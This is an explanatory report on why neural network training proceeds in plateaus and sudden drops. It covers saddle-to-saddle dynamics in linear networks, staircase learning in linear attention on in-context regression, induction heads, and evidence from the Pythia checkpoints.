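# Sequential feature learning and the sudden appearance of abilities during neural network training

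## What does it mean for a neural network to learn in steps?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training changes the weights through many thousands of small updates until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. Although each update is small, performance often stays flat for a long stretch, improves a great deal within a short one, and goes flat again. Researchers can explain this mathematically in some simple networks, where the network learns one separately learnable part of the task (a *component*, also called a feature or mode), stalls, and then learns the next. This is called sequential feature learning. Language models also acquire some abilities suddenly during training, but it is an open question whether the two patterns have the same cause.

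### Training, checkpoints and seeds

Training relies on a measure of error called the *loss*. A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$. This is about 0.69 for $p = 0.5$, about 4.6 for $p = 0.01$, and zero only for $p = 1$. The training loss is the average of these losses over a batch of text.

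*Gradient descent* lowers the loss by following its slope. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, so each update moves every weight a small way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales each update to the weights. One update is a *training step*, so "step 512" means the 512th update, not a sudden jump. Where the gradient is close to zero, the weights barely move and the loss curve has a flat stretch, called a *plateau*. The fast fall in loss that ends a plateau is a *drop*.

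To find out when a network changed, researchers need *checkpoints*, which are copies of its weights from different moments of training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run any test on it later, including tests that nobody had thought of when it was saved. Chance can also affect when a network changes, because the initial weights are random and the training text comes in a random order. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices. If a model acquires an ability at step 3,000 with one seed and at step 30,000 with another, and nothing else differs, the timing depends largely on chance.

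### What a transformer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which are the only parts that carry information from one position in the text to another.

A head has three weight matrices. From the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ it computes a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from, and values determine what it copies. The match between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ gets a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

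$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, which is multiplied by one more matrix and then added to the vector at that position.

Because of the exponentials, a modest change in the scores is enough to move a head from attending equally to every token to attending almost entirely to one. With three tokens, scores of 0, 0 and 0 give each token a third of the attention. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the first token 79%, and scores of 5, 0 and 0 give it about 99%. Attention that falls on a few relevant tokens out of many is a *sparse attention pattern*.

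Attention makes a second kind of learning possible. Take the text "Velm Dorrick arrived late. Everyone greeted Velm". A good language model gives "Dorrick" a high probability as the next word, even though the name is made up and appears in no training text. Using the earlier part of a prompt to make predictions, without any change to the weights, is called *in-context learning*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented the language model GPT-3, made the idea famous by putting examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, with no gradient updates. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used a broader measure, based on the fact that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than early ones. They subtracted the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. The more negative the result, the more the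 model gains from context.

In-context learning happens within a single prompt, but a model acquires the ability to do it during training, and can do so suddenly. This ability seems to depend in part on *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

### Loss steps, mechanism steps and behaviour steps

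When people say a model "suddenly learned" something, they may mean any of three things. A *loss step* is a sudden fall in the training loss. A *mechanism step* is a sudden change in an internal structure, such as an attention head. A *behaviour step* is a sudden change in performance on a task. A change is sudden if most of it happens within a small part of training.

An invented run shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a small transformer has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and trains for 10,000 steps, and the test consists of prompts like the one about Velm Dorrick. At the start the model spreads its probability evenly, so the loss is $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8. Between steps 100 and 300 it falls to 7.5, because the output layer has picked up how common each token is. The heads still read all earlier tokens about equally, and the test score is zero. That is a loss step without the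 other two. (One could count the table of token frequencies as a mechanism too. The label depends on which structure one tracks, and here it is the heads.)

Around step 2,000, one attention head in the first layer switches within a hundred steps from attending to all available tokens to attending only to the previous one. By itself, this helps the model predict a few common word pairs. Although the mechanism changes suddenly, the loss falls by only 0.01, which is less than its normal variation between batches, and the test score stays at zero.

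Then, from step 4,000 to step 8,000, a head in the second layer gradually learns to use the first head's output. The probability of the right surname rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5, while that of the strongest wrong candidate stays near 0.3. The test counts only the most probable token, so the answer changes from wrong to right at about step 6,000. This happens on nearly all the prompts at about the same time because they are so alike. The score therefore rises from zero to almost 100% in a few hundred steps, even though the loss and both heads change gradually.

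Real runs mix these cases. The total loss is a particularly poor guide to the other two because it averages over everything in the text. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the average falls by 0.003, which is too little to see on a loss curve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, point out that a smooth total can be the sum of many abrupt changes at different times, so the lack of a visible bump is no evidence against such changes. When the induction heads described by Olsson and colleagues form, in-context learning improves sharply, but the effect on the training loss is a small bump that is only just visible.

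A network's mechanism and behaviour can also change at different times. The best-known case is *grokking*, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Barez and colleagues describe how the part that handles new examples grows gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers. Performance jumps only when that part dominates. They therefore use *phase transition* loosely to mean a marked shift in behaviour or internals, without assuming that the two shift together or that either is strictly discontinuous. Most writing on language models does not use the term in its stricter physics sense.

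### Sudden over training, or sudden over size

The word "emergence" is also ambiguous. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example is a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then well above chance at about $2 \cdot 10^{22}$ operations, which corresponds to 13 billion weights. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at $10^{23}$ operations and 68 billion weights. Wei and colleagues noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, and researchers then had a long dispute over how much of the pattern the scoring creates.

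Each point on their plots is a separate model, tested after training. The horizontal axis is size or computation, so the plots don't show how any one model acquired the ability. A model with 13 billion weights might have learned arithmetic slowly over its whole run or within a hundred training steps, and its point would be in the same place. Public discussion began with emergence over size, but this report is about sudden changes within a single model during training.

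The two kinds of emergence may still be connected. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave small language models a prompt with a repeated string of numbers and looked for the first checkpoint at which the most probable next token was correct. This checkpoint varied widely between seeds but came earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, while some smaller models did not succeed before training ended. If the ability appears abruptly in each run, and sooner in larger models, then at the end of training most small models will lack it and most large ones will have it. This plausibly explains the pattern for copying a string, but extending the explanation to three-digit arithmetic in models at least thirty times larger is a guess.

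### The Pythia models

Work of this kind needs checkpoints, and most families of public models came with very few. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists one for GPT-2, two for OPT and eight for BLOOM. The Pythia suite has 154 per model. It began with eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and later added models with 14 million and 31 million. All sizes train on the same text in the same order, at 2,097,152 tokens per training step, for 143,000 steps or about 300 billion tokens. The checkpoints come from initialisation, from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then from every 1,000th step.

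The original suite had one run per size, so researchers could not tell whether a pattern would recur or was an accident of that run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size and fifty in all. In these runs, a new seed changes both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches, so a difference between two runs can come from either.

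The fifty runs look much alike on average. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests begins to rise around step 1,000 at every model size, and only two runs end up as outliers. Both are runs of the model with 410 million weights, and both had *loss spikes*, which are sudden rises in the loss and a sign of unstable training. The runs agree much less on individual questions, with pairs settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes it easier to reconcile the regularity that van der Wal and colleagues report with the scatter that Baherwani and colleagues found on single prompts, because runs can have similar averages over many questions even if they learn to answer a given question at different steps. For their accuracy curves, van der Wal and colleagues also tested only about every 10,000 steps after step 3,000, so a shift of a few thousand steps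 would not show.

Even the full set of Pythia checkpoints is too coarse to show the shape of a fast change well. A thousand Pythia steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If the same token counts hold for Pythia, that window runs from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and contains exactly one checkpoint. A transition that takes 50 steps and one that takes 900 can look identical if both fall between neighbouring checkpoints. The Pythia models are still good for finding out in what order things happen and how much the timing varies with the seed and the size.

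### From simplified attention to real training

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of how gradient descent trains *linear attention*, which is attention without the softmax, on a simple in-context task. When the model has separate key and query matrices, as real transformers do, and starts with small weights, the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. In this setting, the mechanism and the behaviour change together at each drop in loss, as a head aligns with one more direction of variation in the inputs and the model's in-context predictions improve.

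The process that produces the staircase in linear attention may not be what causes sudden changes in the training of real language models. Barez and colleagues say the link between this kind of dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established for realistic transformers. Similar loss curves can't settle the question, because many different processes produce a plateau followed by a drop. Better evidence would be a match in the details the theory predicts: the order in which components are learned, the number of heads that change at each drop, how the length of a plateau depends on the initial weights, and what the partly trained model computes between drops.

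## Why would gradient descent learn one component at a time?

One of the simplest networks that learn in steps is a linear network without attention. It has two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and turns an input $x$ into the output $W_2 W_1 x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this case analytically in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, and much of the later theory starts from their solution.

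### Two weights in a row

The solution uses the singular value decomposition to split the task into components. Each component links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its strength $s$ (a *singular value*) measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The component that separates animals from plants is stronger than those that separate bird from fish or tree from flower, because it explains more of the data.

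To learn a component, the network must build up a product $u = ab$. Here $a$ is the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and $b$ is the weight from there to the output pattern. Learning is complete when $u = s$, and until then the component contributes $\frac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$ to the loss. Gradient descent with very small updates gives

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

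where $\tau$ is a unit of time that grows as the learning rate shrinks. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight. While both are tiny, neither can grow quickly, however large the error is, and this causes the plateau.

If both weights start small, $a = b$ is a reasonable approximation. The product rule then gives $\tau\,du/dt = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u)$, or

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u)$$

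This is the equation for a population that grows exponentially until it runs short of food. For a start value $u_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

Setting $u = s/2$ gives the time at which the component is half learned, $t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)$. For two components with strengths 3 and 1, the formulas give these times:

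| Start value $u_0$ | Strength $s$ | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.97τ | 1.33τ | 1.70τ |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.20τ | 0.56τ | 0.93τ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.10τ | 2.20τ |

With the smaller starting value, the network learns the strong component almost completely before it makes much progress on the weak one, so the loss falls in two steps. The first removes 4.5 of the initial loss of about 5 and the second removes the other 0.5, so the second step is much easier to miss. With the larger starting value, the two curves overlap and the loss falls smoothly.

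The rise from 10% to 90% takes $\ln(81)\,\tau/2s$ regardless of the starting value, so smaller initial weights delay the rise without slowing it. The added delay is about three times as long for the component of strength 1 as for the component of strength 3. At $u_0 = 10^{-6}$, the stronger component is half learned at 2.49τ and the weaker one at 6.91τ, with a long plateau in between. With strengths of 1.1 and 1 and $u_0 = 0.001$, the half-learning times would be 3.18τ and 3.45τ. Each rise would take about 2τ, so the two would merge into one. In this model, separate steps require small initial weights and strengths that are far enough apart.

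A network with a single weight matrix doesn't learn in steps like these, because the steps depend on having two layers whose weights multiply. Instead, each component grows from zero as $s(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$, so every component reaches half its final value at 0.69τ, regardless of its strength $s$.

The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions, and that the components start out on separate directions in the hidden layer, where they can't interfere with one another. Random initial weights break the second assumption, so Saxe and colleagues simulated a network that started from small random weights and learned 1,000 output features for 32 inputs. The formula still matched its learning curves reasonably well. It also matched those of a network with a nonlinear activation function (tanh), though they warn that the tanh result probably depends on the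 task.

### Saddle points and the wait to leave them

At $a = b = 0$ both rates of change are zero, so a network that started exactly there would never learn. But increasing both weights together lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it, so the point is not a minimum. It is a *saddle point*, a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads to lower loss.

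Near this saddle, $ab$ is negligible compared with $s$, so the equations simplify to $\tau\,da/dt = sb$ and $\tau\,db/dt = sa$. The sum $a + b$ then grows as $e^{st/\tau}$. Weights of initial size $\varepsilon$ take about $(\tau/s)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to reach size 1, so making them ten times smaller adds $2.3\tau/s$ to this time. These times hold for plain gradient descent, but some other optimisers can leave a saddle sooner.

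With two components of strengths 3 and 1, the gradient is zero when the network has learned neither component, only the strong one, only the weak one, or both. The first three cases are saddles. Small initial weights put the network near the first saddle. As the strong component grows, the network moves close to the second, where the weak component is still almost zero and training stalls again. The network never comes near the saddle with only the weak component. This pattern of lingering near one saddle after another is called *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. Linear networks of this kind have no local minima apart from the best solutions, so a plateau delays training but doesn't stop it permanently.

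The closer the network gets to the saddle, the longer it stays nearby. While the strong component's weights grow from $\varepsilon$ to 1, the weak component's weights grow from $\varepsilon$ to about $\varepsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and strengths 3 and 1, this is about 0.01, so the network passes close to the saddle. If the strengths are instead 1.1 and 1, it is about 0.5, so the network doesn't get close to the saddle.

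### When a wide network behaves like a narrow one

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this picture beyond linear networks to networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), convolutional networks, and linear attention. Zhang et al. divide a layer into *units*, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across the input) or attention heads. They call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units, which may not match what a person would find simple.

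Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached the best solution it can express. One can build a wider network that computes the same function by copying the neuron and dividing its output weight between the original and the copy. The gradients of both neurons are proportional to the gradients in the narrow network, which are zero, so the wide network is also at a point of zero gradient. But there is usually a way to lower the loss using the extra neuron, so the narrow network's best solution is typically a saddle of the wide one. The same construction works for two neurons, three neurons and so on, which gives a series of saddles. In many architectures, one can add a neuron whose weights are all zero instead of copying one.

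This shows that the saddles exist but not why training would go near them. Training would go near them because two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so each update leaves them identical. Similarly, in a ReLU network, neurons whose weights are positive multiples of one another remain so. A layer of 50 such neurons can compute only what one neuron can, and exact gradient descent would keep it that way. Mathematicians call a set of weights that training can't leave an *invariant manifold*.

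The weights of a randomly initialized network lie near such a set, but not exactly on it. These small deviations matter little while the network is improving its one-unit solution. Once that solution is as good as it can get, the gradient that drove the improvement vanishes, but the deviations keep growing. Eventually they are large enough to lower the loss, and the network begins to behave like one with two units. For learning to happen in distinct steps, the deviations must grow at very different speeds, so that the network gains the equivalent of only one unit at a time.

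### How data and initialisation each set the plateaus

Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why the speeds might differ. In a linear network, the difference comes from the data. The weights of all hidden neurons grow fastest along the strongest component, so all the neurons line up with it at first.

In linear attention, differences in the initial weights can be enough to make heads learn at different times. Each head multiplies its key, query and value weights together, so near zero the growth of each weight depends on the product of the other two. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is $dv/dt = v^2$, with the solution $v(t) = 1/(1/v_0 - t)$. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, then at $t = 99$ the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.038, so the first head's lead has grown from 25% to a factor of 26. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the lead would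 still be 25%. One head can therefore become large while the others stay near zero, even if all components are equally strong.

The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations with three components. When they made all strengths equal, the linear network kept only its first plateau, while linear attention's plateaus shortened but remained. Adding hidden neurons to the linear network made little difference. Adding heads to linear attention shortened its plateaus, because with more random draws the largest initial values lie closer together. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus in both.

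In another of their simulations, a linear network learned in steps even though its initial weights were large. Those weights nearly all lay along a few directions, so the network began close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell at once, then went through plateaus and S-shaped drops. Learning in steps depends on whether the network starts out behaving almost like a narrower one, and small random weights are one way to arrange this.

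They also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each drop in the loss coincided with the growth of one more singular value of the first-layer weights, meaning the layer had begun to use one more direction. The plateau between drops was longer for pairs that are harder to distinguish. For the linear network, the strength $s$ that determines the length of this plateau is 3.90 for 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5. Since the wait is roughly proportional to $1/s$, the plateau should be nearly three times as long for the second pair. Zhang and colleagues report that the strengths approximately match the observed durations. This is good evidence that the mechanism works on real images, but the initial weights were typically about one millionth in size, far smaller than is usual in practice.

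The theory also implies that some networks shouldn't produce a staircase. If one unit can express the full solution, as in linear networks with a single output number and linear attention with merged key-query weights, training has only the first plateau. The theory covers only the start of training in tanh networks. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the neurons first line up along one direction as they do in a linear network. But proportional weights do not stay proportional under tanh, and the theory does not predict what happens after the first drop. The tanh network of Saxe and colleagues may have followed the linear curves only because the task suited it.

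A network with large random initial weights can learn strong components faster than weak ones without any plateaus. In this setting, known as the kernel regime, the weights change so little that the network is almost linear in them, and the loss falls fastest at the start and then ever more slowly. A model that learns strong components before weak ones has therefore not necessarily moved from saddle to saddle.

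### Learning to add, one frequency at a time

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of learning on a task that no linear network can solve. The network has to combine several elements of a *group*, a set of operations that one can chain together and undo. One example is adding hours on a clock, where 9 and 5 make 2. Another is rotating and flipping a triangle, where the order of the operations matters.

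In the clock example, the network receives each hour as the same list of 12 numbers, shifted round by a different amount. The list is a sum of waves with different frequencies, and each frequency is a component of the task. A two-layer network that starts with vanishingly small weights learns the frequencies one at a time, starting with the one with the largest amplitude in the list. During a plateau, neurons with tiny weights turn towards the frequency that would most reduce the remaining error. Then the weights of a group of these neurons grow quickly, and the loss drops. Encoding the hours with a different list can reverse the order in which the frequencies are learned, even though the clock arithmetic stays the same.

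For groups in general, a component $\rho$ may need matrices instead of single numbers to describe it. The network learns the component with the highest score first:

$$\text{score}(\rho) = \frac{\lVert \hat{x}[\rho] \rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

Here $\lVert \hat{x}[\rho] \rVert$ is the amplitude of the component in the encoding, $k$ is the number of elements to combine, $n_\rho$ is the size of the matrices, and $C_\rho$ is 1 for components that equal their own complex conjugate and 2 for others. Other things being equal, components with smaller matrices score higher, especially for long sequences. If two components have amplitude 1 and $C_\rho = 1$, one that needs $2 \times 2$ matrices scores 0.71 times as much as one that needs single numbers when $k = 2$, and 0.25 times as much when $k = 5$.

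Experiments by Marchetti and colleagues show this order for two-element tasks on several groups. Their proof relies on the limit of vanishing initial weights, learning rates adjusted for each neuron, and training on all the data at every update. It also assumes that neurons that have just grown large keep to their component while the loss falls. Marchetti and colleagues observed this in practice but did not prove it.

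### What is proved so far

According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, mathematicians have proved saddle-to-saddle dynamics for the whole of training only in the *diagonal linear network*, and only in the limit of small initial weights. In this kind of network, each input number passes through its own chain of weights and never mixes with the others. For fully connected linear networks, there are results for the case where the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the small initial weights already line up with the components, much as in the derivation above. When the initial weights are small and random, researchers understand the path to the first saddle after the origin well, but not the path to the later ones.

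Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and invariant manifolds exist in both shallow and deep networks, but they do not fully prove that training moves from one saddle to the next. They support that claim with proofs about the early phase of training, heuristic arguments and simulations. This part of the analysis covers only two-layer networks with particular activation functions, trained on squared error with infinitely small updates.

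*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses how these networks escape the first saddle, where all weights are zero. The escape time is far more sensitive to the scale of the initial weights, $\varepsilon$, in deeper networks. With $L > 2$ weight matrices, it grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{L-2}$ once the weights point in an escape direction. Halving the initial weights therefore doubles the escape time for three matrices and multiplies it by 16 for six. With two matrices, halving them only adds a constant to the escape time.

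Bantzis and colleagues prove that along the fastest escape path, the later layers of a deep enough network are close to *rank one*, meaning that each passes on little more than a single direction. The early layers can be more complicated. For eight points on a circle with alternating labels, the fastest escape for a three-layer network uses two directions in the first layer. Its speed is 0.5, compared with 0.414 for the best escape that uses one direction in every layer. So the rule of one new direction per drop doesn't have to hold in every layer of a deep ReLU network.

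The theorem describes the fastest escape but does not guarantee that gradient descent finds it. In the experiments on the circle, wide networks found the faster escape more often than narrow ones, and Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that very wide networks find the fastest escape in general. They also trained a six-layer network on MNIST and saw two plateaus. One direction dominated every layer after the first escape, most clearly in the later layers, and a second appeared towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four. One would expect these results if deep ReLU networks also move from saddle to saddle, but for deep nonlinear networks, everything after the first escape is still unproven.

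## What do the idealised attention models predict?

One layer of linear attention is simple enough to follow through training, from the first plateau in the loss to the last drop. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2025 for a model that learns to solve regression problems from the examples in its prompt. Their equations explain why the loss falls only once when the key and query weights are merged, but when they are separate, can fall up to once for each direction in which the inputs vary.

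### A new regression problem in every prompt

Each training sequence consists of $N$ solved examples and one question. An example is an input vector $x_n$ of $D$ numbers and its answer $y_n = w \cdot x_n$, where $w$ is a hidden vector. The question is another input, $x_q$, for which the model must output $w \cdot x_q$. The loss is the average squared error. For each sequence, a new $w$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance in all directions. Memorising any one $w$ doesn't help, so a model can only do better than always guessing zero if it infers $w$ from the examples. This task is called *in-context linear regression*, and $N$ is the *context length*.

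The inputs also follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Their covariance matrix $\Lambda$ describes how the entries of $x$ vary, individually and together. Its eigenvectors $e_1, \dots, e_D$ are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, from largest to smallest, are the variances along them. If the inputs were people's heights and weights on comparable scales, $e_1$ would run from short and light to tall and heavy, and $e_2$, with a smaller eigenvalue, would separate slim people from stout ones. These directions are the components of the task, and the eigenvalues are their strengths. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of $\text{tr}(\Lambda)$, the sum of the eigenvalues.

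Zhang and colleagues set a few of the layer's weights to zero at the start and prove that training on this task leaves them there. The rest of the layer uses the examples only through a single vector,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n$$

which measures how the answers correlate with each entry of the inputs. For long contexts, $\beta$ is close to $\Lambda w$. It contains the hidden rule, but with every direction multiplied by its eigenvalue. To answer correctly, the layer has to learn to undo this multiplication.

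### Merged weights give a single drop

With merged weights, head $i$ has a $D \times D$ key-query matrix $U_i$ and a *value weight* $v_i$, which is a single number. The prediction of a layer with $H$ heads is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\, \beta^\top U_i\, x_q$$

Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of $D^2$ products, each of one entry of $\beta$ and one entry of $x_q$. These products are cubic features of the prompt, because each multiplies an answer, an entry of an example input and an entry of the question. If we treat the list of these features, $z$, as the input, the layer is an ordinary two-layer linear network, $\hat{y} = w_2^\top W_1 z$. The first-layer weights $W_1$ are the entries of the matrices $U_i$, the second-layer weights $w_2$ are the value weights, and each head is one hidden neuron. The two models compute the same function of the same weights, so with the same optimiser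 and initial weights they also train identically.

This network has a single output number, so it has only one input-output pattern to learn. Training can stand still in just two situations, or *fixed points*. One is the saddle where all weights are zero, and the other is the set of weights that reach the lowest possible loss. A network that starts with small weights therefore waits near zero and then drops once. Zhang and colleagues estimate the wait as

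$$t_{\text{plateau}} \approx \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Lambda^2 \rVert} \ln \frac{1}{w_{\text{init}}}, \qquad \lVert \Lambda^2 \rVert = \sqrt{\lambda_1^4 + \dots + \lambda_D^4}$$

where $w_{\text{init}}$ is the initial size of a layer's weights and $\tau$ is the unit of time from the linear-network derivation. For eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the norm is 0.188. An initial size of 0.01 gives a plateau of about 24τ, and an initial size of 0.001 gives about 37τ.

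If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the whole curve is S-shaped and has an exact formula. There is no full solution for unequal eigenvalues, but it is known how the weights change. During the plateau, the key-query matrices of all heads align with $\Lambda^2$, which favours the strong directions. During the drop, they turn towards the final solution, which is roughly $\Lambda^{-1}$ and favours the weak ones. The strong directions therefore still improve first, but no new plateau has to follow, because the value weights are already large and the key-query matrices can adjust freely. All heads have the same key-query matrix up to scale, so eight heads are equivalent to one.

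After training, the layer computes

$$\hat{y} = \beta^\top \left( \Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \text{tr}(\Lambda)\, I}{N} \right)^{-1} x_q$$

For long contexts this becomes $\beta^\top \Lambda^{-1} x_q$, which removes the unwanted eigenvalues from $\beta$ and gives the answer of ordinary least-squares regression.

### Separate weights give a staircase

In a real transformer, a head compares keys and queries of length $R$, usually much smaller than $D$. This length is the *rank* of the head. In the simplest case, $R = 1$, each head has one key vector $k_i$ and one query vector $q_i$:

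$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\, (\beta \cdot k_i)(q_i \cdot x_q)$$

Such a head projects the examples onto one direction and the question onto one direction, then multiplies the results. If both directions lie along $e_1$, the head handles only the part of the problem along $e_1$. Solving the whole task takes $D$ heads. With at least that many, the layer can express exactly the same functions as with merged weights, and training reaches the same solution by a different path.

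The path is longer because training can stall in many more places. For every subset of the $D$ eigenvectors, there is a fixed point where the layer handles those directions as well as it can and ignores the others, which gives $2^D$ different functions, or 16 when $D = 4$. Training stalls at such a point because no change to the weights would reduce the error along the directions in the subset, and the key and query cannot start to grow along the ignored ones. Along an ignored direction, the gradient for the key is proportional to the query's extent in that direction, and the gradient for the query is proportional to the key's extent, so if both extents are zero, they stay zero.

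A layer that starts from small random weights comes close to only $D + 1$ of these points. It begins near the one where it has learned nothing, then learns $e_1$, then $e_2$, and so on in order of decreasing eigenvalue. Every point on this route except the last is a saddle. With $D = 4$, six of the points correspond to having learned exactly two directions, but training passes near only the one with the two strongest.

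The order comes from the growth near zero, where the equations for one head are

$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = k^\top \Lambda^2 q, \qquad \tau \frac{dk}{dt} = v\, \Lambda^2 q, \qquad \tau \frac{dq}{dt} = v\, \Lambda^2 k$$

The part of the key and query along $e_d$ then grows by a factor of $\exp\left(\frac{\lambda_d^2}{\tau} \int v\, dt\right)$. The integral is the same for all directions, so the part along $e_1$, which has the largest eigenvalue, grows fastest. With eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, by the time the part along $e_1$ has grown 100-fold, the others have grown only about 13-fold, 3-fold and 1.3-fold. A head that becomes large enough to affect the loss therefore points almost entirely along $e_1$. Once it has removed the error in that direction, $e_1$ drops out of the equations for the remaining heads, and their parts along $e_2$ grow fastest.

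One head does this while the rest stay small, since growth that multiplies three weights together greatly enlarges small initial leads. The three weights of a head also stay nearly equal in size. The differences $\lVert k \rVert^2 - v^2$ and $\lVert k \rVert^2 - \lVert q \rVert^2$ don't change during training, and they are almost zero if the initial weights are. Zhang and colleagues use these facts to replace the whole system by an equation for one number. If the growing head has $k = q = v\,e$ for the next eigenvector $e$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and all other heads stand still, then

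$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3 \left(1 + \frac{1 + \text{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}\right) v^5$$

The first term makes the head grow, slowly at first and then explosively. The second term is negligible while $v$ is small and stops the growth when the head's contribution, $v^3$, reaches its best value. This value is about $1/\lambda$, as expected for a head that must undo a multiplication by $\lambda$.

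Not all of this is proved. Zhang and colleagues show that the fixed points exist and work out how the weights grow near each saddle, but the one-number equation assumes that a head points exactly along one eigenvector, which is only approximately true. They support the equation by solving it numerically and comparing the solution with a simulated run, where the value weights closely follow the predicted curves.

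### Four directions, worked through

Their main example has $D = 4$ directions with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a context length of $N = 31$ and four heads of rank one. When the layer has learned the $m$ strongest directions, its loss is

$$L_m = \text{tr}(\Lambda) - \sum_{d=1}^{m} \lambda_d \left(1 + \frac{1 + \text{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda_d}{N}\right)^{-1}$$

For $m = 1$, the bracket is $1 + 3.5/31 = 1.113$, so learning the strongest direction lowers the loss by $0.4/1.113 = 0.36$. The other values follow in the same way:

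| Directions learned | Loss, $N = 31$ | Loss, very long contexts | Next eigenvalue $\lambda$ | $1/\lambda^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues trained six such layers from different random weights, and the plateaus closely matched these levels. The match is also evidence about the order in which the layers learned the directions, because the level depends on which directions a layer has learned. A layer that had learned only the second-strongest direction would plateau at 0.74 instead of 0.64.

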